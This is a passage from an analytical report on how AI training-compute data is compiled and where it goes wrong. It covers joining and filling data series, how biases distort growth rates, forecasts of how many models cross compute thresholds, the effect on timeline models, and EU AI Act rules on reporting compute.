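Whitfill and Wu replied that an error of this kind need not affect σ. Suppose the true research compute is q times their figure. The baseline equation then becomes

ln(assumed research compute ÷ headcount) = constant − ln q + σ × ln P

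If q is unrelated to P, the regression still recovers the correct σ. They added that the objection should make people less certain of the estimates anyway.

The algebra is right, and it means that the size of the error isn't what matters. If research compute was always 27 times the assumed figure, the baseline σ is unaffected. It is also unaffected if q was 10 at one company and 30 at another, provided that neither changed over time. In general,

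estimated σ = true σ − (slope of ln q on ln P)

P rose strongly between 2014 and 2024 because compute became much cheaper, so anything else that rose or fell steadily over those years would be correlated with it. If P rose tenfold and q threefold, the slope would be about 0.48, and the estimate of σ would be too low by that amount.

The value of q may have changed for two reasons. Developers have become more secretive, so the sums of known training compute may fall further below the true total in later years. Companies may also have changed how they divide their computing between experiments and final runs. But the breakdowns published for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each cover only about a year, so they can't show a trend.

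The baseline result is fairly robust to this. If q rose with P, the true σ is higher than 2.58. For σ to be below 1, q would have to have fallen by about 1.6% for every 1% rise in P.

The reply doesn't work for the frontier-experiments model, where q is proportional to the number of frontier experiments. Assuming that q doesn't respond to prices therefore assumes part of the answer. If companies ran more experiments as compute became cheaper, the true σ would be higher than −0.10. It would exceed 1 if q rose by more than 1.1% for each 1% rise in P, holding training compute fixed. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check whether it did.

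The published margins of error don't cover this either. Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data, which roughly doubled the standard errors, from 0.34 to 0.66 in the baseline and from 0.18 to 0.42 in the other model. But they drew the errors in each variable independently. Independent errors tend to average out across rows, but a ratio that drifts over ten years biases the slope in one direction. The sample also has only four companies, which is very few for estimating how much the results would vary with a different sample.

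The evidence therefore somewhat supports the view that AI companies used much more training compute per employee as compute became cheaper. It is of very little help in judging whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### OpenAI's 2018 series and later data

Growth rates for training compute raise similar problems, because OpenAI's 2018 series and the later ones come from different compilers. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year, while the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022 means about 4.3 times. Someone who joined the two series end to end might conclude that growth slowed sharply in 2018.

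Before joining two series, it helps to check whether they agree on the models they share. AlexNet is not useful for this because later compilers probably copied OpenAI's value. OpenAI's estimate for the Transformer, 0.089 petaflop/s-days or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, is 10% above Epoch AI's worked example but less than half of what Google later measured. OpenAI also estimated compute for five systems both by counting operations and from hardware time, and the two estimates for each system differed by at most about 40%. Differences of this size are much too small to explain the gap in growth rates.

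The choice of years explains more. Sevilla and his colleagues refitted their own data to roughly the period that OpenAI had covered, and then to the years after it:

| Data | Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | September 2012 – December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | December 2017 – February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months |
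| Sevilla and colleagues | September 2012 – February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |

The two compilations almost agree for the same years. But growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the fitted lines don't meet. The line for the earlier years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 20 times lower. The later data probably include many more models of ordinary size.

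Multiplying the growth in the two parts would give a 200-million-fold increase in compute, while the single line through all the data rises by a factor of about 900,000. Most of the difference arises because the multiplication ignores the drop where the two parts join.

A few very large models also strongly affect the trend. DeepMind released two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero remained the largest model in the data for almost four years. Such models make the trend steeper when they come at the end of a series, as in OpenAI's, and flatter when they come at the start of a later one. Lyzhov, who extended OpenAI's series in 2021, found that the largest model of 2020, GPT-3, had used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that growth had stalled.

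Sevilla and colleagues see a separate trend for the largest models starting in late 2015, but a single trend that slowed down would also fit their data. They chose the large-scale models by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that matched their choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. So there is no single correct way to continue OpenAI's series, because it depends on which later models belong in it.

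OpenAI later extended its series back to 1959. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. The estimates for the older models are also less precise, because OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude, not for accuracy within a factor of two or three. A chart that joins the two parts without error bars hides this difference in precision.

Summaries can also misstate the period a trend covers. In their text, Sevilla and colleagues correctly describe the two-year doubling time as covering 1959 to 2012, but their summary table extends it to 2018, which would mean the slow trend continued through the years of fastest growth. In *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, AI Impacts gives an older version of the figure for the faster period, a 3.5-month doubling time, and states that it had not verified the calculations.

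More recent publications give rates closer to the later data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites growth of 4 to 5 times a year for notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI gives about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. The rates are similar, but they describe different groups of models, so joining them into one series requires the same checks.

### Chip makers that appear in 2024

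Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index charts the world's AI computing capacity using data from Epoch AI. It reports that capacity grew 3.3 times a year from 2022 and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google, but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which a footnote partly explains.

These three makers had sold AI chips before 2024, so recorded sales jump when the data starts to include them. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, recorded sales rise by 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, from 534,000 to 925,000 H100-equivalents. Counting only Nvidia and Google, the rise is 30%.

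Epoch AI doesn't correct for the missing years because, it says, the late entrants made up less than 10% of total chip production as of early 2024. But in its own data, they account for 232,000 of the 925,000 H100-equivalents sold that quarter, or 25%. Their share is 9% only when measured against all the chips recorded since 2022. That total excludes their earlier sales, which are the missing data, so the low percentage can't show that the missing data are unimportant.

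Epoch AI's conclusion that the effect on growth is small holds up better than the argument for it. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to quarterly sales, and repeating the fit with different sets of makers gives these rates:

| Makers included | Quarters | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five | All of 2022 to 2025 | 3.4 times |
| All five | Without the first and last quarters | 3.9 times |
| Nvidia and Google | Without the first and last quarters | 3.6 times |
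| Nvidia only | Without the first and last quarters | 3.3 times |

All of these rates fall within Epoch AI's 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The late entrants raise the rate from 3.6 to 3.9. Including the final quarter lowers it again, because Nvidia's figures stop on 26 October 2025 and Google's on 2 November. Epoch AI marks these entries as incomplete, but its published rate of 3.3 is closest to the fit that treats them as full quarters.

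The late entrants have a larger effect on growth measured over a single year. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, sales grew 7.9-fold counting all the recorded makers and 5.9-fold counting only Nvidia and Google.

The AI Index total for the end of 2025 seems to omit the 1.02 million H100-equivalents that AMD had sold by September, because AMD has no entry for the final quarter. The running totals for the other makers are 11.38 million for Nvidia, 3.10 million for Google, 1.88 million for Amazon and 0.71 million for Huawei. They add up to 17.07 million, exactly the total on Stanford HAI's chart.

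Carrying AMD's last total forward would have been right here, because chips already sold still count and Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired ones. Doing so would raise the figure to 18.1 million. The same technique is much riskier for training compute, because an analyst can infer little about how much training a company did in one year from how much it did the year before.

Some of the quarterly figures also come from dividing up longer periods. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each reporting period when a company's periods don't match calendar quarters. Amazon's estimated sales are the same in all four quarters of 2024 and then more than double in the first quarter of 2025. Huawei's are flat within both years, with a jump between them. These steps come from the method, so they aren't evidence that Amazon's sales suddenly grew in January 2025.

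Estimates for a single maker can still be fairly good. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares its estimates of Nvidia's sales with Nvidia's own statements. Epoch AI estimated sales of 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation, compared with Nvidia's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million of the next generation, compared with Nvidia's 3 million. Epoch AI has since added another Chinese maker, Cambricon, so anyone comparing old and new copies of the series needs to check which makers each includes.

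A newer estimate avoids most of the late-entry problem by starting in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since then, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The changing list of makers didn't cause the slowdown, because growth also slowed for Nvidia and Google alone. Their combined sales grew 5.9 times between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, but only 2.8 times a year between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

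### A procedure for joining and filling

These problems don't mean that researchers should use only complete data, because hardly any exists for AI companies. Four steps would make it much safer to join sources and fill in missing years.

1. Flag every filled cell. Next to each value, a second column can show whether it is reported, estimated, carried forward, interpolated or assumed. In Whitfill and Wu's panel, nearly the whole research-compute column would carry a flag. Empty cells need a flag too, so that software doesn't read them as zeros, as seems to have happened with AMD.

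2. Keep each source's definition with its numbers. A column called "training" should state whether it covers final runs only or experiments as well, and whether a year refers to spending or to release. An analyst would then have seen that a ratio based on $3 billion of "training" doesn't apply to Epoch AI's compute figures. The same step separates quarterly sales of chips from the total stock.

3. Overlap the sources before joining them. DeepMind's wages could come from both its accounts and the salary sites for 2014 to 2023. If the sites were always 30% higher, the analyst could rescale them and join the series. If the gap kept changing, no single correction would work. When there are no years in common, as with the chip makers that enter in 2024, it is better to report growth for a fixed group of makers and show the wider total separately.

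4. Rerun the analysis without the filled values. For Whitfill and Wu, this means leaving out the carried-forward years, not just 2024. Research compute is harder, because without the one-third rule there is almost nothing left. The useful test there is to let the ratio change over time, say from one third in 2014 to nine in 2024, and see whether σ stays on the same side of 1. Replacing one third with another constant would test nothing, because the constant drops out of the calculation.

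## How do errors in the data carry into growth rates and forecasts?

How far a growth rate is wrong depends less on the size of the errors in individual figures than on how those errors change over time. Suppose the largest training run quadruples every year. An analyst estimates each year's run and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates. The table gives the true values and three flawed sets of estimates, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

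| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 4.0 |
| Random errors | 2 | 2 | 16 | 128 | 128 | 3.5 |
| Constant bias | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 4.0 |
| Drifting bias | 1 | 3.4 | 11 | 38 | 128 | 3.4 |

Random errors make some estimates too high and others too low. Here they lower the fitted growth rate to 3.5 times a year, and the same errors in the opposite directions would raise it to 4.6. But the points scatter around the fitted line, so the 90% range for the growth rate is wide (about 2 to 6) and includes the true value. With more models, independent errors largely average out. For example, a dataset might contain 60 models spread evenly over six years, all with Epoch AI's Likely label, which allows an error of a factor of ten in either direction. If compute really grew 4.5 times a year, random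 errors would usually put the fitted rate between 3.8 and 5.3.

A constant bias, which makes every estimate wrong by the same factor, doesn't affect the growth rate. If every estimate is twice the true value, the trend line on a log scale is higher but has the same slope. The bias does affect results that depend on absolute values, such as the number of models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

A drifting bias is more dangerous. In the last row, the estimates are correct in the first year and only half the true value by the fifth. They lie almost exactly on a straight line, so the statistical range around the fitted rate of 3.4 is very narrow and excludes the true rate of 4. Adding more models with the same bias would only make the wrong answer look more certain. In general,

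measured growth = true growth × (bias at the end ÷ bias at the start)^(1 ÷ years)

Post-training could easily cause a drift like this. If it grew from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in two years, a series that left it out would show compute growing about 3.6 times a year when the true rate was 5 times. The ratio of research to training compute in Whitfill and Wu's panel could have the same kind of error.

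### Errors measured in years

A growth rate also makes it possible to express an error in one model's compute as a length of time:

years = log(error factor) ÷ log(growth per year)

At 4.5 times a year, the margins of the confidence labels are equivalent to these periods:

| Label | Margin either way | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 0.7 years |
| Likely | 10 times | 1.5 years |
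| Speculative | about 31 times | 2.3 years |

The margins apply in both directions, so the full range for a Speculative estimate covers more than four and a half years of progress. Comparing two models combines the errors in both estimates. If both estimates are Confident and their errors are independent, the 90% margin for the gap between the models is about a year either way. Even estimates with the best label may therefore be too imprecise to support a claim that one developer is six months behind another in training compute.

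### The latest growth rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. The sample is the five largest models at any time, and the 90% range is 4 to 6 times a year. This difference compounds, so after five years the low end means about 1,000-fold growth and the high end nearly 7,800-fold.

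Several other published rates describe related quantities and are easy to confuse. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | Epoch AI |
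| Training compute of AI models | Since 2010 | 4.4 times | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of notable models | Since 2010 | 4.1 times | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | 2023 to 2025 | About 4 times | Epoch AI |
| World's AI chip capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3 times | Stanford HAI |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

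The overview of the 2026 AI Index makes confusion more likely by describing the 3.3 figure as growth in the computing power "behind these models", even though most of the world's AI chips are never used in a frontier training run.

The estimate of OpenAI's capacity is a useful outside check because it relies on the company's reported power use rather than on entries for individual models. Capacity that grows 4 times a year can support training runs that grow 5 times a year for a while, if each run takes a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. If only the share changed, it would have to rise by 25% a year and would more than double in four years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at a similar pace, 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic. These rates make 5 times a year plausible for the recent past but hard to sustain.

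The slower growth of supercomputers is weaker evidence against it, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The paper may therefore have missed some of the most important machines.

### China and everyone else

The choice of models and the shape of the fitted line can also change a growth rate. Epoch AI tested several choices when it compared language models developed in China with those developed elsewhere, using its database as of 7 January 2025. For each group, it kept the models that were among the ten largest at release, then removed non-language models. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It also excluded DeepMind's two unusually large Go programs.

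Growth may speed up or slow down partway through a trend, so Epoch AI let the fitted line change slope once, with or without a sudden jump. It required at least ten models on each side of the break and rejected any downward jump as implausible at the frontier. It chose the date of the break using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. When two types of line had nearly equal scores, it preferred the one that better predicted held-out data, or the simpler one if they predicted about equally well.

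Under these rules, growth in China slowed in October 2021 to 2.9 times a year, while growth elsewhere continued at a steady 4.8. Other reasonable choices give different results:

| Choice | China | Elsewhere | Widening of the gap in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models, published fit | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 times |
| Single largest model | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 times |
| Ten largest models, lowest BIC score | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 times |

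Epoch AI says the trends are not highly sensitive to using one model instead of ten. This is fair for each trend on its own, but the difference between them changes a good deal. Compute grew faster outside China in every row, so that conclusion is fairly safe, though how fast China was falling behind is much less certain.

The results also depend on the minimum number of models required on each side of a break, which Epoch AI calls "somewhat arbitrary". Lowering this minimum from ten to five puts a break in the non-Chinese trend in late 2019 and reduces the estimated growth after it from 4.8 to 4.4.

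The rule against downward jumps could distort future estimates of growth. Training runs at the frontier are unlikely to shrink suddenly, but the recorded ones could if a few large developers stopped disclosing. A line that can't jump down would show that drop as slower growth.

### Models that are missing

Growth rates can be wrong even if every estimate in the database is right, because the missing models aren't a random selection. For example, two developers might both quadruple their compute every year, with one always using four times as much as the other. If the larger developer stops disclosing enough for anyone to estimate its runs, the largest recorded run will be a quarter of the true largest, a gap equal to one year's growth. If this happens during a five-year period, growth over that period will appear to be about 3 times a year instead of 4. If the secrecy then continues without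 spreading to the other developer, later growth will look right again, because the recorded maximum will stay at a quarter of the true one.

Epoch AI's database may already be missing the largest training runs. As of September 2026, it still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the frontier had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, so either growth had slowed or the database was incomplete.

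There is some evidence for each explanation. Transformer describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments and more efficient methods rather than ever larger pre-training runs. On the other hand, OpenAI could have reached 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by using half of its end-of-2025 capacity for about 130 days at 35% utilization, and it has added chips since.

OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its models predict text after pre-training. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. This suggests that pre-training at one leading company advanced in bursts, which a single growth rate since 2020 would hide. However, the measure isn't a measurement of compute, since better data or methods could produce the same pattern.

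When the largest training runs are missing from the data, smaller models may qualify for a sample of the top five by compute and pull the fitted line down. If no known model is large enough to qualify, the sample gains no new points and the published growth rate still describes earlier years. A published rate that stays at 5x per year is therefore weak evidence that growth has continued.

Epoch AI tried to reduce the bias in its China comparison by adding 11 models whose compute it inferred from test scores, and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring for data up to January 2025, but Epoch AI doesn't use that method for reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier.

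Stanford HAI warns that recent comparisons between American and Chinese models can't be fully substantiated because of the same gap in disclosure. The 2026 AI Index still finds that American models use more compute. Their true lead could be larger than estimated if the database lacks the largest American runs, or smaller if secretive American developers train more efficiently than the reference models, since estimates from test scores would then exaggerate the lead.

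Even a constant bias in one group's figures would change the estimated length of its lead, because a lead depends on levels of compute. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese developers, whose training compute was growing 2.9 times a year, would take about two years to reach the level others had already reached. If the non-Chinese figures were all twice the true values, the lag would be about 16 months.

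Epoch AI's staff made a special effort to find Chinese models, and it used its full database because those models had been less likely to count as notable. It acknowledges that its coverage of China may still be worse, since models announced only in Chinese are harder to discover.

### Forecasting how many models pass a threshold

Incomplete data for recent years create a similar problem for forecasts of the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed levels of training compute. It fits its trends to 2017–2023 and leaves out 2024 because the database was still missing many of that year's models. This was sensible, since the AI Index's count of notable models for 2024 later rose from 61 to 98. But leaving out a year corrects only for late additions, not for models whose compute nobody can ever estimate, and it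 makes the forecast depend on older data.

The assumed growth of compute was another source of uncertainty. Kumar and Manning worked with rates of 6.3 and 3.4 times a year, which lead to totals that differ by a factor of six after three years. Their forecasts for models above 10²⁵ FLOP were:

| By the end of | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
| 2028 | – | 103–306 |

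Epoch AI's list, the best available count, has 33 models. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, and no later count appears to have been published, so the forecast for the end of 2026 can't yet be tested. Projecting the forecast back from the end of 2025 at the same rate of increase gives about 34 models in mid-2025, very close to Epoch AI's count.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, only a few months before the count, and relied on Epoch AI's data, so the test was short and not independent. The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently exclude, so the true number could be as high as 55. On the other hand, eight of the 33 have no compute figure, and six have estimates of no more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all the estimates were 25% too high, correcting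 them would leave the growth rate unchanged but remove those six models, almost a fifth of the count.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that people expected tens more models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. This fits the forecast increase of 32 during 2026, but "tens" would fit many other forecasts too.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treated the incomplete years differently. The number of notable models with a compute estimate had fallen slightly since 2021, and Epoch AI suspected that missing data caused most of the fall. A year-old copy of the database was good evidence for this, because it showed the decline starting even earlier. In its median scenario, Epoch AI extended the trend since 2010, including the weak recent years, and projected 162 such models in 2030. In its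 most aggressive scenario, it assumed that late reporting caused the whole decline, fitted the trend only up to 2021, and projected 310.

The median scenario also assumed that training compute would grow 4.6-fold each year. It projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across the scenarios for the later date. The mid-2025 list includes only two models above that level, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is rated Speculative. Grok 4 is a third known model above that level. The gap between three known models and the forecast of about ten could mean that the forecast was too high or that most of the others are undisclosed.

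Epoch AI tested its method on past data and found that two-year forecasts missed the number of new models by 5 on average, and five-year forecasts by 8.5. These tests compared forecasts with the number of models in the database, and both excluded models with no compute estimate. The forecasts could therefore match the database and still undercount the models that exist.

### Forecasts of AI progress

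Some forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability take compute growth as an input, so errors in that input carry into the forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson that predicted human-level AI in 2040 with Davidson's own settings. That forecast is now out of date because compute grew faster than expected.

A more recent example is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its model has two main equations:

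growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

f = sigmoid(v × ln(C × S ÷ E))

C is compute, L is human research labour, and S is software efficiency, which measures how much more a given amount of compute achieves with better methods. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the value of C × S at which AI can do half of them. The other symbols are constants. Compute enters the model twice because it both makes the best AI system more capable and speeds up research into better software.

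METR assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Its median estimate for when AI can do 99% of AI research and development tasks is 2032. METR tested how this date changes with the model's uncertain parameters but kept the assumed growth in compute fixed.

Rerunning the equations with the other parameters in the middle of METR's ranges also gives a date in the second half of 2032 or soon after. If compute only doubles each year until 2029, the date is a little over a year later. If it grows fivefold each year, the rate for frontier training runs, the date is two to three years earlier. An analyst who picked the wrong row from a table of growth rates could therefore change the forecast by more than two years.

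Many forecasters now expect faster progress than METR's February result suggested. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that there was a substantial chance AI could fully automate AI research in 2027. Forecasts shifted after a new METR report from inside Anthropic, not after a revision of the compute data.

Compute has a stronger effect in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI system completes with a given reliability. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 at 50% reliability. They assume that computing for experiments is the main limit on better algorithms, which rules out an explosion in software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Their forecast then follows from a simple proportion,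 with growth measured in logarithms:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Reducing compute growth from 2.6 to 2 times a year would lengthen the wait for any milestone by 38%. A milestone six and a half years away would be delayed by two and a half years, about twice the delay in METR's model.

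To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off at the highest compute levels. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

Errors in the historical data would not affect this forecast if it simply continued the past trend in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, then converted dollars into FLOP using guesses about chips, prices and utilization. Suppose this gave past growth of 5 times a year when the true rate was 4. Continuing the trend would put the same error in both past and future compute growth, and the two would cancel out.

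The error doesn't cancel when the future path of compute comes from another source, such as a company's spending plan. If compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the horizon would double every 10.6 months in a forecast based on the correct history and every 12.3 months in one based on the wrong history. Six doublings would take 5.3 and 6.1 years, respectively.

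## Do legal reporting duties fill the gaps?

Developers of the largest models must now report training compute to the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The reported figures are confidential, and developers do not have to publish them. California and New York use training compute to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover, but neither state requires developers to publish the number.

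### Who reports to whom in the EU

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has reported it.

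The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, because companies allocate chips to large runs well in advance. A notified figure may therefore describe a planned run rather than a finished one. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

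These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the EU market when the duties began. This extension covers many of the models whose compute is most disputed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. It does not cover GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

Developers must also keep technical documentation. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the code includes a *Model Documentation Form* with different levels of detail for different readers:

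| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, one significant figure | A range | Nothing |
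| Energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The two sets of authorities get this information only if the AI Office requests it. The public gets none of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have to publish only a summary of the content they used for training.

With a completed form, the AI Office could try both operation counting and the hardware-time method, which is more than outsiders can do for most closed models. But the form has a field for total parameters and none for active ones, so operation counting would fail for mixture-of-experts models unless the AI Office also asked for the active parameter count.

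Rounding chip-days is also a problem. The form's example entry is 400,000 A100-days and 200,000 H100-days. Those chips would perform 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilization, just below the threshold, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40%, just above it. Rounding to one significant figure could change either result by another 20%.

Some companies that modify someone else's model need to know its original training compute, which the form doesn't give them. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. To apply that rule to a closed model, the company may have to estimate the original compute from outside, as Epoch AI does.

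### How developers should calculate compute

The European Commission's guidelines describe the same two formulas that Epoch AI uses, and they count every operation equally whatever the number format. A developer may choose any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the actual compute could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. This margin is much tighter than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows under its best confidence label.

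A 30% margin is reasonable for a developer that can measure its own utilization, but the Commission's examples show how much harder the calculation is without that measurement. For an unnamed language model with about a billion parameters, the Commission multiplied 370,000 H100-hours by an assumed utilization of 50% and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the standard formula, a model of that size would need roughly 100 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, while the largest dataset in the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion.

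The assumed utilization is probably much too high. At 14%, the rate implied by Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the same hours would give 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and about 31 trillion tokens. The hours may also have included work other than pre-training. The Commission used this model as one of eight examples to justify its lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, which identifies general-purpose models. The model passes that threshold at either utilization, so the possible error doesn't undermine the threshold.

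### Can outsiders tell which models are covered?

Suppose Epoch AI lists a closed model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the label Speculative. The estimate is three times the EU threshold, but its 90% range runs from about 9.5 × 10²³ to 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or from about a tenth of the threshold to nearly a hundred times the threshold.

If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model is above the threshold depends heavily on its label:

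| Label on an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95% | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 78% | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 70% | 3 × 10²⁶ |

With ten such Speculative entries, an analyst could expect about seven to be above the threshold but couldn't tell which. The same uncertainty affects Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

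Even an exact compute figure wouldn't always settle a model's legal status. The Commission may have accepted a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, or it may have designated a model below the threshold.

Outsiders who monitor compliance have to judge for themselves which models pose systemic risk. For *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research group in Ireland, looked for the summaries of training content that developers must publish. It found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL had no official statement that either model poses systemic risk, so it inferred that both do because they are large and among the most advanced.

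### What should count as training compute?

Compilers and regulators also disagree about which computing to include. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of certain helper models.

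The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, prefers a narrower count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises the forum for counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches of a training run. The forum would also let developers skip calculations that depend on the length of the text, such as the attention comparisons. Those comparisons added only about 9% to the count for Llama 3.1 405B, so most of the dispute is about the other exclusions.

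The paper argues that narrow rules let developers leave out large parts of development. It proposes counting all the compute a project uses, with two main exceptions. Developers wouldn't count the compute behind open resources that already existed, or compute used only to reduce risks to society. The second exception avoids penalising a company for safety research. The paper also calls for itemised reports, which would let a regulator apply a different definition later without asking for new data.

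Epoch AI's usual scope is narrower than the Commission's:

| Activity | Epoch AI | European Commission | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Left out | Left out | Counted, unless already open |
| Training models that score answers | Left out | Left out | Counted |
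| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out | Counted |

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Under the Commission's rules, DeepSeek would add the compute used to generate post-training material with an R1-series model, but not the compute used to train that model. Under the broadest rules, it would add both, along with earlier research and test runs. Cottier and colleagues' multipliers of 1.2 to 4 for such work would put V3 between 4.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the accounting rule alone could decide whether V3 passes the threshold.

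The broad approach is harder to apply because developers share experiments and data between models, so someone must decide how much of that compute to count toward each model. The Commission's rule on generated data faces a similar objection, since a company may use only part of a large generated dataset in the final training run. But leaving out all this compute creates a loophole. A developer could train a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on its outputs. If generating the outputs took little compute, the smaller model would stay below the threshold.

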